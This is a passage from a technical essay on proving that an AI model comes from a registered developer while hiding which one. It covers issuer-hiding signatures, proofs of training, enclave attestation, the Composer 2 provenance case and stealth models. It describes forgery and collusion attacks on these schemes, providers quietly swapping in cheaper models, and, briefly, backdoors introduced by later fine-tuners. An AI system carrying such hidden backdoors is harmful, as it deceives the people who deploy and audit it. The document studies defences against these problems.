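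For a short register, the firm can make its proof with tools from the previous section. Suppose the developer has the private key *k* and the public key *y* = *g*<sup>*k*</sup>. Its signature on *m* consists of two values, *t* and *s*, that satisfy *g*<sup>*s*</sup> = *t·y*<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* is a hash of *t* and *m*. The firm reveals *t* but keeps *s* secret. For each listed key *y*ᵢ, the hospital computes *t·y*ᵢ<sup>*c*</sup>. One of the 50 results equals *g*<sup>*s*</sup>, and the firm uses an either-or proof to show that it knows the exponent of one of them. Anyone who knows such an exponent has a valid signature from the corresponding developer, so the firm can't make the proof without a signature from a listed developer. The proof takes about 3,200 bytes.

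### The signed list

In 2021 Jan Bobolz and four colleagues, who gave issuer hiding its first formal definition, found a way to keep the proof the same size however long the list is. Xie, Song and Cai (2025), in *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks*, set out the protocol before proposing a replacement. Applied to models, and without its revocation step, it works like this:

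1. The developer signs the model hash *m* under its public key *pk*, which gives a signature *σ*.
2. The verifier decides which developers to accept, creates a key pair of its own and signs each accepted developer's public key. It publishes these signatures as its list.
3. The prover finds the verifier's signature *τ* on *pk*. It then proves in zero knowledge that it knows three values, *pk*, *σ* and *τ*, for which two checks succeed: *σ* is a valid signature on *m* under *pk*, and *τ* is a valid signature on *pk* under the verifier's key.
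4. The prover includes an identifier for the session in the hash that produces the challenge.

The verifier sees only *m*, its own public key and the proof. The signature *τ* serves the same purpose as an accumulator witness, because only accepted keys have such a signature. The proof doesn't need to include the other 49 keys, so its size stays constant.

A verifier's signature on a key doesn't expire, so to remove a developer, the verifier has to create a new key pair and re-sign all the remaining keys. Xie, Song and Cai object that verifiers would have to keep updating their lists and holders would have to keep fetching them. That objection is fair for a large network where issuers come and go every day, but the operation counts and timings that Sanders and Traoré give imply that signing the whole list for 50 developers takes less than 30 milliseconds.

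The proofs are also small and quick to make and check. Sanders and Traoré put the size at 688 bytes and estimate 6 milliseconds to make a proof and 9 to check it, for a passport with 13 attributes of which the holder reveals three. Xie, Song and Cai report 74 and 95 milliseconds, but their proof also had to show that the holder was over 18 and that the credential was still valid. Either delay is negligible for something a firm does once, when it buys a model.

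### Hiding the key without a zero-knowledge proof

Much of the overhead comes from proving in zero knowledge that a hidden signature is valid under a hidden key. Sanders and Traoré avoid this proof. In their scheme, developer *i* has a private number *y*ᵢ and publishes a fixed group element raised to that power. The system does the same with another secret number, *x*. A signature on *m* is a pair of group elements in which the second is the first raised to the power *x* + *y*ᵢ*m*. A verifier normally checks this with a bilinear map and the developer's public key, so it has to know whose key to use.

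To avoid singling out one key, the verifier uses all of them. With three developers, it starts from *x* + (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)*m*, and the prover supplies a correction that takes out the surplus. If developer 2 signed the model, the correction is (*y*₁ + *y*₃)*m*:

*x* + (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃)*m* − (*y*₁ + *y*₃)*m* = *x* + *y*₂*m*

So far, anyone could cheat by putting all three keys into the correction. That would leave only *x*, and anyone can make a valid pair for *x* from public values. The verifier therefore picks two secret numbers, *a* and *b*, and publishes each key disguised with the exponent *a*(*y*ᵢ + *b*). The prover must build the correction from these disguised keys. The verifier then divides the correction by *a* and adds 2*bm* to its own side, which balances exactly two keys. A cheat who uses all three is left with an extra −*bm* and can't cancel it without knowing *b*.

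The correction would also reveal the developer, because a verifier could compute all three possible corrections and compare. The prover prevents this by adding a random number to the correction and subtracting the same number from the exponent in the signature. The two changes cancel out in the check, and each element looks random on its own.

The resulting proof contains three group elements. It takes 224 bytes if the holder hides some of the signed content and 192 bytes if everything signed is visible. The 192-byte version suits models because the buyer has to see the hash anyway. For the passport example, making and checking a proof each take an estimated 3.6 milliseconds. Based on the same timings, making a proof for a single visible hash should take less than half a millisecond, and checking it about 1.4 milliseconds.

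However, checking a proof requires *a* and *b*, so a hospital can check proofs made for its own list but can't pass them on to anyone else. It could also forge them, because anyone who knows *b* can put all the keys into the correction and cancel the leftover term. The proof would therefore be useless as evidence if a regulator later asked the hospital to show that it had bought a registered developer's model.

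### From 2025 to 2026

Later work has mostly adapted the idea to a signature scheme that the industry is more likely to use, and then removed the verifier's secret. *Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials* (Katz and Sefranek, 2025) adapted it to BBS signatures. These are a leading candidate for a standard in anonymous credentials, which Google, Apple and Cloudflare have all shown interest in. According to a draft standard, *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2024), a signer can sign several messages at once and the holder can later choose which to disclose. A developer could therefore sign the model hash together with a version number and a release date, and the firm could show a hospital only the hash.

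Katz and Sefranek's scheme still needs a secret to check a proof. Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann (2026), in *Constant-Size Issuer Hiding for BBS Credentials via Randomizable Keys*, argue that such secrets are a burden to manage and affect privacy and security in practice. They instead disguise the issuer's public key with a random factor and adjust the signature to match. Their proofs have a constant size, and anyone can check them.

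*Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Tokens and Credentials from Key-Randomizable Signatures* (2026), by the same three researchers with Katz, Sefranek and Watson Ladd, describes a more general approach for any signature scheme whose keys the holder can disguise in this way. The holder has to prove that the disguised key belongs to someone on the list. The size of an either-or proof grows with the list, though more elaborate methods reduce this to logarithmic growth. Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann see the growth as a problem for lists of hundreds or thousands of issuers, but a register of frontier developers is much shorter.

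All these schemes require developers to use a suitable type of signature. Xie, Song and Cai avoid this requirement by using a zk-SNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that works for almost any computation. Their system, IRAC, puts the accepted issuers' keys into a Merkle tree and proves that one of those keys passes an ordinary signature check. With 128 possible issuers, making a proof took 375 milliseconds on a Mac mini and checking it took 2 milliseconds. They tested it with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, but on an elliptic curve chosen so that the proof would need less computation.

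For AI models, it matters more that anyone can check a proof than that the proof is small. The same proof might go to a broker, a firm, several hospitals and an auditor, and none of them will care whether it takes 200 bytes or 3,000. The 2024 and 2025 schemes are therefore less suitable than the 2021 scheme with a list that the registrar signs once for everybody. The 2026 schemes look better still, but they come from recent preprints, and a registrar would be unwise to adopt one before other cryptographers have spent a few years trying to break it.

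### Security as a pair of games

A scheme has to prevent two things: forging a proof without a listed key, and finding out which listed developer signed. Sanders and Traoré define both as games between an attacker and a challenger. The forgery game, with developers as the issuers, goes like this:

1. The challenger creates key pairs for the developers and gives the attacker the public keys.
2. The attacker chooses which of these keys go on the list, and the challenger plays an honest verifier for that list.
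3. The attacker may ask any developer to sign any hash and may try out proofs on the verifier.
4. The attacker names a hash that no listed developer has signed, and wins if the verifier accepts its proof for that hash.

The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

The game for anonymity is like the guessing game in *ZKPROV*, with developers in place of datasets. It gives the attacker much more power than the forgery game does:

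1. The attacker controls the verifier and every developer. It picks a hash, two developers and a valid signature on the hash from each of them. It also supplies the verifier's list.
2. The challenger checks that both signatures are valid and that the list is well formed.
3. The challenger secretly picks one of the two signatures at random and makes a proof from it.
4. The attacker guesses which developer's signature the challenger used.

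The scheme hides the developer if no attacker can do noticeably better than chance at guessing which of two developers signed a model. The test needs only two developers because if no attacker can tell any pair on the list apart, none can pick the signer out of a longer list.

Sanders and Traoré prove unforgeability in the generic group model. In this idealized setting, attackers can combine the group elements they have seen and test whether two results are equal, but can't exploit the way a computer represents them. For 50 keys and an attacker who performs 2<sup>80</sup> group operations, their formula gives a chance of forgery below one in 10<sup>28</sup>. Real attackers aren't limited to these operations, so the proof is good evidence of security but not a guarantee. *Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials* (Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues, 2026) proves its own scheme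 secure in the algebraic group model, which restricts attackers less. They can use the representation, but whenever they produce a new group element, they must be able to say how they built it from earlier ones.

Anonymity is better protected. Katz and Sefranek describe their scheme's anonymity as "everlasting", as do Kaaniche and colleagues, meaning that the cryptographic assumptions have to hold only when the prover makes the proof, much as with the RSA accumulator proofs described earlier. Sanders and Traoré's scheme shows how this is possible. If the list is well formed, proofs from developer 2 and developer 3 follow exactly the same probability distribution, so a proof contains no information about which of them signed. A dishonest verifier could break this anonymity only by getting the prover to accept a malformed list beforehand.

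A weakness of the forgery game is that it assumes every listed developer is honest. Sanders and Traoré consider this assumption natural, because a dishonest issuer on the list can sign anything, which makes unforgeability meaningless. Kaaniche and colleagues consider it unrealistic and describe attacks in which a user who colludes with just one accepted issuer can forge credentials on any content and pass as a customer of any issuer on the list. Nobody can find out which issuer helped. They propose a stricter definition that allows for dishonest issuers, and a scheme that meets it.

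No definition can stop a registered developer from signing somebody else's model, but Kaaniche and colleagues are right that hiding the signer makes this problem worse. If one of 50 developers sold signatures to unregistered companies, all 50 would be under suspicion and the guilty one could deny it. They propose adding an opener, a party who can identify the signer.

### Lists designed to expose the signer

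The games also take the list as given, but a dishonest verifier can choose a list that exposes the signer. The crudest attack is to accept only one developer, so that any valid proof identifies the signer. Sanders and Traoré point out that issuer hiding is meaningless unless at least two issuers on the list could plausibly have signed. In their example, adding a university to the list of possible issuers of a driving licence would fool nobody. Similarly, a list of six developers hides very little if the product is a chatbot and five of them make only image generators. Adding dummy keys wouldn't help either, because an official register has to record which company owns each key.

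A verifier could instead ask for several proofs against different lists. If a broker can prove that the developer is among one half of the 50 but not the other, the verifier can split that half again and keep going, finding the developer in at most six rounds. The verifier could also send different brokers different lists, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

All of these problems can be solved by not letting the verifier choose the list. The registrar can publish every version of the register in a public append-only log, and independent organisations can keep copies and compare them. The prover then makes proofs only against the latest logged version and includes that version's hash in the proof. This also protects the verifier in schemes such as IRAC, where the holder chooses the list and could otherwise add the key of a shell company.

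Even if a list contains the right names, a verifier that adds its own data to each key could prepare that data incorrectly to make each developer's proofs recognizably different. Provers can detect this. The 2021 scheme lets them check every signature on the list, and Sanders and Traoré's scheme requires the verifier to publish a proof that it prepared the data correctly. Sanders and Traoré suggest that users' devices could run this check at random with a small probability, since with enough users somebody would catch a bad list. That works for millions of passport holders but not for AI models, because there would be too few proofs. If provers checked one time in 100 and made only 50 proofs a year, they would have about a 40% chance of catching a bad list within a year. They should check every time, which would take less than 20 milliseconds for 50 keys.

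### Stolen and lent keys

A thief with a developer's private key can sign any model as a registered developer. Xie, Gai and colleagues (2025) warn in *SLVC-DIDA* that someone who compromises an issuer's signing key can forge credentials and hide having done so. Anonymity makes the theft harder to notice. A developer would probably hear about an unfamiliar model released under its own name, but an anonymous proof gives the victim no reason to look.

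One remedy is a tag that only the owner of the key can recognize. Let *h* be a group element computed from the model hash, and let *k* be the developer's private key. The developer publishes *h*<sup>*k*</sup> with each proof and shows in zero knowledge that the exponent matches one of the listed keys. To everyone else, the tags on different models look unrelated. The owner can compute its own tag for each model in a public log and check whether that tag appears on any model it didn't sign. But a thief who has *k* can use the same method to identify every model the developer has signed. Anyone who breaks the underlying cryptography in the future can do this too, so the anonymity is no longer everlasting.

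*SLVC-DIDA* gets rid of the issuers' signing keys. It records every credential in a Merkle tree on a blockchain and keeps the approved issuers in a second tree, and a zero-knowledge proof links a credential to some approved issuer. A forger would therefore have to add an entry to a public record. This seems elaborate for a register of 50 companies, especially since a simple public log of model hashes and tags would also leave a trace of the forgery.

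If a developer's key is stolen, the registrar has to replace it, and the developer has to sign its models again. The timing can reveal the developer's name. If the register shows a new key for developer 5 on 3 March and three models receive new proofs on 4 March, anyone can guess that developer 5 made them. To prevent this, all developers could renew all their proofs on the same fixed dates, whether or not their keys have changed.

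Xie, Song and Cai found that holders in the 2021 scheme can keep proving that their credentials are valid after the issuer revokes them. The issuer signs the two ends of a range of valid credentials, and the holder proves that its credential falls within the range. A revoked holder can keep using an old range because the issuer's signatures on it remain valid. IRAC avoids this by applying the sorted-list proof of non-membership from the previous section to the issuer's current list of revoked credentials. A register of models could use a simpler method because the buyer sees the model hash. The registrar could publish a list of withdrawn hashes, and buyers could look the model up.

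A lent key is harder to deal with than a stolen one because the owner is cooperating. Sanders and Traoré mention a standard way to tie a credential to its holder, in which the credential contains a secret key and the holder has to prove knowledge of that key whenever the credential is used. This stops someone who has copied only the credential, but a developer that wants to help an unregistered partner can hand over both. Keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware would prevent copying, but the developer could still sign whatever its partner sent. Kaaniche and colleagues consider a similar case in which a dishonest issuer gives users a sealed device that produces valid proofs on demand.

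A registrar can at least limit the damage. Flamini and colleagues discuss anonymous tokens, which let the holder prove an issuer's authorization only once and so can limit how often someone does something. The registrar could give each developer ten tokens a year, for example, and require one for every new model. A developer that lent out tokens would have fewer left for its own models, and a thief could sign at most ten models. Every developer would need the same limit, or a burst of releases would point to the one with the largest allowance.

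### Reusing a proof for another model

With issuer hiding, a broker can't move a valid proof from one model to another, because the developer's signature covers the hash *m*. The broker would need a signature on the other model's hash, and the forgery game rules out producing a proof without one.

Anonymous signing is easier to get wrong. The developer's credential isn't tied to any model, so the proof is linked to a model only through *m*, which the developer includes when computing the challenge. A broker who changes the model also changes the challenge, and the old answers no longer match it. If a programmer leaves *m* out, the same proof works for every model.

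The same technique prevents other kinds of reuse. Xie, Song and Cai include a session identifier in each proof, and an attacker wins their forgery game by getting a proof accepted in a new session without a valid credential. A proof of a model's origin should also include the version of the register, so that nobody can present a proof from before the developer's removal as a current one. A firm that wants to check that the developer is still on the register today can send a fresh random number and ask for a proof that includes it.

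Public proofs shouldn't include the buyer's name. If a proof covers only the model hash and the register version, the developer can give the same proof to every customer. If the developer instead makes a separate proof naming each buyer, anyone who collects the proofs has a list of its customers. For a company that sells mainly to hospitals in one country, that list may reveal its identity more reliably than anything in the cryptography.

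## Linking the signature to the weights, the training and the served model

A registered developer can sign a model that an unregistered developer trained, and every check described so far will still succeed. If hospitals accept only models from registered developers, unregistered developers will have a reason to buy signatures, and some registered developers will be tempted to sell them.

If a company signs somebody else's model under its own name, people who recognize the model can ask the company for an explanation. They can't ask an anonymous signer, so a buyer depends more on evidence about the model itself. It is easy today to check that the weights are the ones the developer signed, but much harder to check who trained them or which model a remote server is running.

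### Signed weights and provenance chains

Signing a model is ordinary software practice. The Open Source Security Foundation runs a Model Signing project, and Sigstore, a public service, issues signing credentials and logs signatures. Computing the hash takes the most time. A model with 405 billion weights of 16 bits each fills about 810 gigabytes. Hashing it at one gigabyte per second takes 13.5 minutes, which is probably less time than downloading it would take.

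Many deployers don't run the exact files that the developer signed. To save memory, they quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. On a grid with steps of 0.125, for example, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.75. Quantization changes nearly every number in the file, but the model behaves much as before. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, may move the weights less and change the behaviour far more. Both produce a hash that looks unrelated to the old one, so the signature no longer applies, and comparing the hashes doesn't reveal which kind of change was made.

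Fine-tuning can also leave the signed files unchanged. With LoRA, a popular method, the trainer keeps the original weights and stores the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. A firm that checks only the original weights will find the right hash but may still be running a very different model, so the signature should cover the adapter too.

Quantization has a fairly easy remedy. The developer can sign its own quantized versions, or the firm can check the original files before it rounds them. A hospital that receives only the firm's rounded copy would still have to trust the firm. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes the same difficulty with signed photographs. Cropping a picture invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the cropped version, but then the viewer has to trust that software.

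Instead of trying to make one signature survive every change, a developer can record the changes. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a prototype that works like this:

1. A program running alongside the training job hashes everything that goes in and comes out, including datasets, settings and weights.
2. The job runs in an enclave, a part of the processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement about the code it is running.
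3. When the job ends, the program signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the operations between them.
4. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for each input, so a verifier can follow the chain back to the start.
5. A public append-only log stores the records.

The prototype added less than 8% to training time when Spoczynski and colleagues used it to fine-tune a search-ranking model and BERT, a small language model from 2018. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the overhead for a frontier model. The prototype used enclaves in Intel processors, while frontier models are trained on thousands of GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues describe GPU support as an open problem.

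### Proofs of training

An enclave's record is only as trustworthy as the chip, whereas a proof of training relies on mathematics. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, the leading example for neural networks at the time. The developer commits to its dataset and, after every training step, to the new weights. It then proves that the standard training algorithm produced the new weights from the old ones. Each proof also shows that the previous proof was valid, so a verifier has to check only the last one.

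Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took 103 milliseconds, and the proof was 1.36 megabytes, no matter how many steps the training had. Making the proof took 22 minutes for each training step of 16 images. At that rate, one pass through 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps and about 48 days to prove. A model with 405 billion weights is about 40,000 times larger than the one tested.

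In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues raise a different objection to proving every training step. The developer normally picks the random seed that training starts from, so it could try many seeds and keep the one whose model has the bias it wants. The proof would still be valid because the developer did carry out every step correctly.

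They instead prove that the finished model's weights are close to the best possible ones for the data. This works for convex problems, where any low point of the error is also the lowest. Suppose a model has one weight *w* and its error is (*w* − 3)<sup>2</sup>. The slope is 2(*w* − 3), and its rate of change, the curvature, is always 2. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives the distance to the optimum, so a slope of 0.02 means that *w* is 0.01 away from 3. In larger problems whose curvature never falls below some positive number, dividing the size of the slope by that number gives an upper limit on the distance. A prover can therefore work from the finished weights, and the size of the statement doesn't depend on how long the training took.

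Simple statistical models for hospital risk scores can have this convex form, but large language models don't, because their error has many low points. A proof of this kind also doesn't show who did the training, because anyone with the data and the finished weights could make one.

### Proving a frontier training run

The most ambitious proposal is from June 2026. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that earlier systems were slow because of how they were designed, and that a different design could handle frontier models. Three of the systems they review prove something much smaller than a training run:

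| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a finished model | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One pass through a language model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step with LoRA | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

Existing proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while GPUs round their results. For example, BF16, a common format for training, has too few digits to store 257. In BF16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because rounding removes each 1 as it is added, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A proof in exact arithmetic therefore checks a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did.

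The other complaint is that earlier systems try to prove everything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose spot checks:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. Devices that an auditor has attached to the network also hash the traffic between machines.
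3. The auditor picks some steps at random after the hashes are final.
4. The developer reloads the weights it saved for those steps, repeats the calculation, and proves in zero knowledge that a random sample of the operations matches the published hashes.

Most of the expected cost comes from making the GPUs do their additions in the same order every time. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%. Hashing should add another 0.5 to 1.5%. For a training run that costs $100 million, the total would be $2 million to $10 million, not counting the proofs themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast this with an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that the overhead of older methods is about 500,000 times the cost of training. For the same run, that would be about $50 trillion.

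Nobody has built the system, so these figures are targets. One common way of splitting a model across GPUs would add much more overhead, because the existing settings that fix the order of additions reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. The design covers only the first stage of training for dense models, which use all their weights for every word. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights at a time, or the reinforcement learning that usually follows the first stage, though both are common in the most advanced models.

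Even a perfect proof of training wouldn't stop a registered developer from presenting an unregistered developer's model as its own. The unregistered developer could train the model, make the proofs and hand over everything. The register's operator could make this harder by requiring the registered developer to sign the hash in step 1, before anyone knew how the run would turn out. A registered developer could still agree in advance to sign for an unregistered one, but it couldn't buy a finished model and claim to have trained it.

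### What A2-DIDM accumulates

The version of A2-DIDM that Xie and colleagues describe records a model's training history. It is less like a register of developers than the word "accumulator" in its name suggests. The owner saves the model's weights at intervals during training. An "identity record" covers the change from each saved copy to the next and comes with a proof that the change followed stated rules. Together, these records form the training history. The owner then makes an outer proof that all of these proofs are valid and posts it on a blockchain with commitments to the records. The timestamps make it harder for a thief to claim to have had the model first.

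The accumulator postpones and merges the slow bilinear-map calculations involved in verifying short zero-knowledge proofs, so the work on the blockchain stays constant however long the training was. A common way to merge checks is to compute a number for each proof that is zero if the proof is valid. The verifier multiplies each number by its own random value and tests whether the sum is zero. The random values are needed because two bad proofs could give 5 and −5, which cancel in a plain sum but almost never do after random multiplication.

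A2-DIDM checks the training history of one model and has no list of approved companies, so an unregistered developer with a genuine training history could pass. A developer could in principle combine A2-DIDM with a register by proving that it has both a training history for model *m* and a key on the register. For a frontier model, it would first need a proof of training that is practical at that scale.

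### Models behind an API

A firm that rents a model through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them. The provider could show a valid proof of origin for one model but answer requests with a cheaper one. *AEX* cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Performance differed from the official versions by up to 47%, and nearly 46% of the connections they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

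In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated how ready various safeguards are, based mainly on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026. The ratings, from most to least ready, are "currently deployable", "near-term" (two to three years), "requires R&D" (five to ten years) and "speculative".

Proofs of inference, which show that a committed set of weights produced each answer, would suit the firm best. Ansari classes them as "requires R&D", and none of the four companies offers them. zkLLM needed almost 15 minutes per answer for a model far smaller than today's best, and few doctors would wait that long.

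Hardware attestation can link the signature to the model being served. The provider runs the model in an enclave, which hashes the code and the weights as it loads them. The processor signs the hashes with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The firm compares the hash of the weights with the one in the anonymous proof of origin, and if they match, it knows that the model in the enclave is one that a registered developer signed. The firm also needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, because otherwise the provider could attest one model and send the questions to another.

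Enclaves seem practical. Spoczynski and colleagues cite work by Chrapek and colleagues in which enclaves reduced the performance of models such as Llama 2 by less than 10%. Ansari rates attestation as "near-term". Nvidia has documented the necessary features for its H100 and B200 chips, and Google rents out machines with enclaves, but none of the four companies offers attestation through its model API. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Ansari considers a certificate for every answer that ties together the question, the weights and the enclave to be further off, and rates it "requires R&D".

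AEX needs no special hardware. The client sends a random number with its question, and the provider signs hashes of the question and the answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, the provider links them in a chain of hashes, so a broker can't remove, reorder or cut off pieces without the client noticing. If a broker rewrites the answer with permission, it can attach signed receipts that link it to the original. But because AEX doesn't prove the model's identity, a provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model could still produce valid signatures.

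Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning, and Ansari rates this kind of signing as "currently deployable". A second rater, who checked seven of the twenty ratings, rated it one step lower. The signatures let a company's own API recognize its earlier output when a customer sends it back, but outsiders can't use them to check where the output came from.

Attestation therefore looks like the best available choice for rented models, although Ansari finds none of the safeguards adequate against a provider with the resources of a state, which might be able to tamper with the chips. Most hospital suppliers are more likely to face a provider that quietly saves money.

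### How the evidence can identify the developer

Anonymous signing doesn't keep the developer anonymous if the supporting evidence reveals its name. Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference hide the weights and the data, but the developer has to publish the proofs, usually alongside keys, hashes or dates that can identify the developer.

| Evidence | What could identify the developer | Possible remedy |
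|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model signature | The public key | Anonymous signing or issuer hiding |
| Atlas record | The signer's key, and hashes of known datasets or base models | Hidden keys, and commitments in place of hashes |
| Kaizen proof | A dataset commitment that the developer has used elsewhere | A fresh commitment for each proof |
| Spot checks on a frontier training run | The auditor's devices in the data centre, and the public dates of the run | A certificate from the auditor that omits both |
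| A2-DIDM | The blockchain account and the timestamps | A new account for each model |
| Proof of inference | A commitment to the weights that appears under the developer's name elsewhere | A fresh commitment for each service |
| Hardware attestation | A plain model hash that matches a public copy, and sometimes the data centre | A commitment to the hash, signed inside the enclave |
| AEX record | The provider's published signing key | A broker's signature, or a proof that hides the key |

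The spot checks are the hardest to reconcile with anonymity, because an auditor can hardly attach devices to a developer's network without finding out whose network it is. But the auditor could give the developer a blindly issued certificate for the finished model. Buyers would then know that the model had passed an audit, but not whose it was. The auditor would still know the developer's name, so this wouldn't help a developer that wants to hide from everyone.

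AEX can reveal the developer, because clients need the signer's key and normally find it through the provider. A broker could hide the developer by signing in its own name, but clients would then have to take the broker's word for what the record states. The developer could instead sign each answer with an either-or proof over 50 keys. This would add about 3,200 bytes to every reply, which is tolerable for a long medical summary but wasteful for a one-line answer.

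### The Composer 2 case

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 and presented the model as its own, although it had started from another developer's model. The launch materials gave benchmark scores and prices but didn't name a base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Within hours, a model identifier in Cursor's API traffic revealed that Cursor's new coding model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Accounts differ on who discovered this. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Moonshot's own employees, eWeek credits users, and a later congressional report credits an outside developer. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised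 to name it next time.

Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post quoted by Willison (2026), and explained that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later described how Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. Cursor first trained the model further on a large dataset consisting mostly of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. The reinforcement learning updated all the weights, so a model hash would show no connection between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5.

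The omission led two committees of the US House of Representatives to begin an inquiry in April. John Moolenaar, who chairs one of them, told Semafor that Chinese models introduce "hidden vulnerabilities" (*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China reported that much of the American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and they headed one set of recommendations "Know What Is Running". Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out such models because of "geopolitical risk", according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

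Measured by computing, Cursor produced most of Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. But computing is a poor measure of influence, because a flaw in the base model can survive a great deal of later training. Casper and colleagues warn that when several developers modify a model in turn, any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including hidden backdoors, and it becomes harder to work out who is accountable.

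A register should probably treat both companies as the model's producers. Cursor chose the base model, changed it and sold the result, so a hospital with a complaint should be able to hold Cursor responsible. Moonshot trained the base model, so an investigator who suspects a problem with the original training data needs to reach Moonshot. A single anonymous signature from Cursor would help the hospital but not the investigator. It would be valid even if Moonshot were unregistered, and no one would know which company to press for an explanation, as users pressed Cursor in March.

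### A membership proof for every stage

The obvious extension is to ask for a signature at each stage of training. If both companies were on a register, the chain for Composer 2 might look like this:

1. Moonshot signs *m*₀, the hash of Kimi K2.5, as a model that it trained from scratch.
2. Cursor signs *m*₀ together with *m*₁, the hash of the model after the extra training on code.
3. Cursor signs *m*₁ together with *m*₂, the hash of the final model.
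4. The seller gives the buyer *m*₂ and three proofs, each showing that a key on the register made one of the signatures.

The seller can't reveal *m*₀, because anyone can download Kimi K2.5 and compute the hash. Instead, the seller would have to commit to *m*₀ in the first two records and prove that both commitments hide the same value. Moonshot wouldn't need to take part in the sale. If it had published a signature with its open weights, Cursor could use issuer hiding to prove that it had a valid signature.

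A complete chain would show the buyer that a registered developer had vouched for every declared stage. Without an extra proof, the buyer couldn't tell whether one company or three had signed. The chain also wouldn't show that the stages happened or that the list was complete. Cursor could sign *m*₂ alone and declare that it had trained the model from scratch, and every signature in the shorter chain would be valid. A developer that had built on an unregistered base model would have the strongest reason to do this, since a chain that included the base would fail at the first stage.

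Detecting the omission requires evidence about the training itself. If the whole job had run under Atlas, the records would list the hash of Kimi K2.5 among the inputs. A developer could change the hash by altering the base slightly beforehand, but the records would then contain a large file of weights with no history, which a verifier should reject. A proof of training could also require the initial weights to come from a public random seed, which would rule out a hidden base. However, the June 2026 proposal wouldn't work yet for Composer 2, because Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and Cursor's last stage was reinforcement learning.

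Joining such proofs is a separate research problem. In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked verified data, training and use from end to end. They argue that cryptographers need to design proofs that are compatible with each other as well as fast.

Tracing a model's weights back to earlier weights would not reveal distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers to capabilities extracted from American models. A distilled model can start from random weights, so its developer could truthfully sign it as trained from scratch. The other model's answers would appear only in the training data, so a proof that hides the data would also hide the distillation.

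Longer chains also weaken anonymity. If only four registered developers release open base models, a proof for the first stage hides the base model's developer among those four, and the size and design of the final model may rule out three of them. A buyer that wants to avoid Chinese models might ask for proof that the developer is on a list that excludes Chinese companies, which narrows the candidates further.

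The buyer may have good reason to ask about the model's base. According to Constantin, DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. A hospital supplier could face a similar delay if it discovered that the base was unacceptable after installing the model.

It may be better not to hide public base models. The register could require developers to name any open-weight model they started from and let them stay anonymous for the later stages. A buyer of a model like Composer 2 would then know that it began as Kimi K2.5 and that a registered developer had modified it. The modifying company would give up little secrecy if many others used the same base. The rule would still depend on honest declarations until someone can verify the training.

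## What anonymous frontier models on the market show

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof can't stop a buyer from recognizing the model. Stealth models, which companies offer to the public under a codename without naming the developer, give some idea of how quickly that recognition happens. They also show whether people will use a model without knowing who made it.

### Demand for unnamed models

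Many stealth models appear on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models through a single API. OpenAI previewed GPT-4.1 there in April 2025 under the names Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha. In February 2026 a model called Pony Alpha appeared, and five days later the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system.

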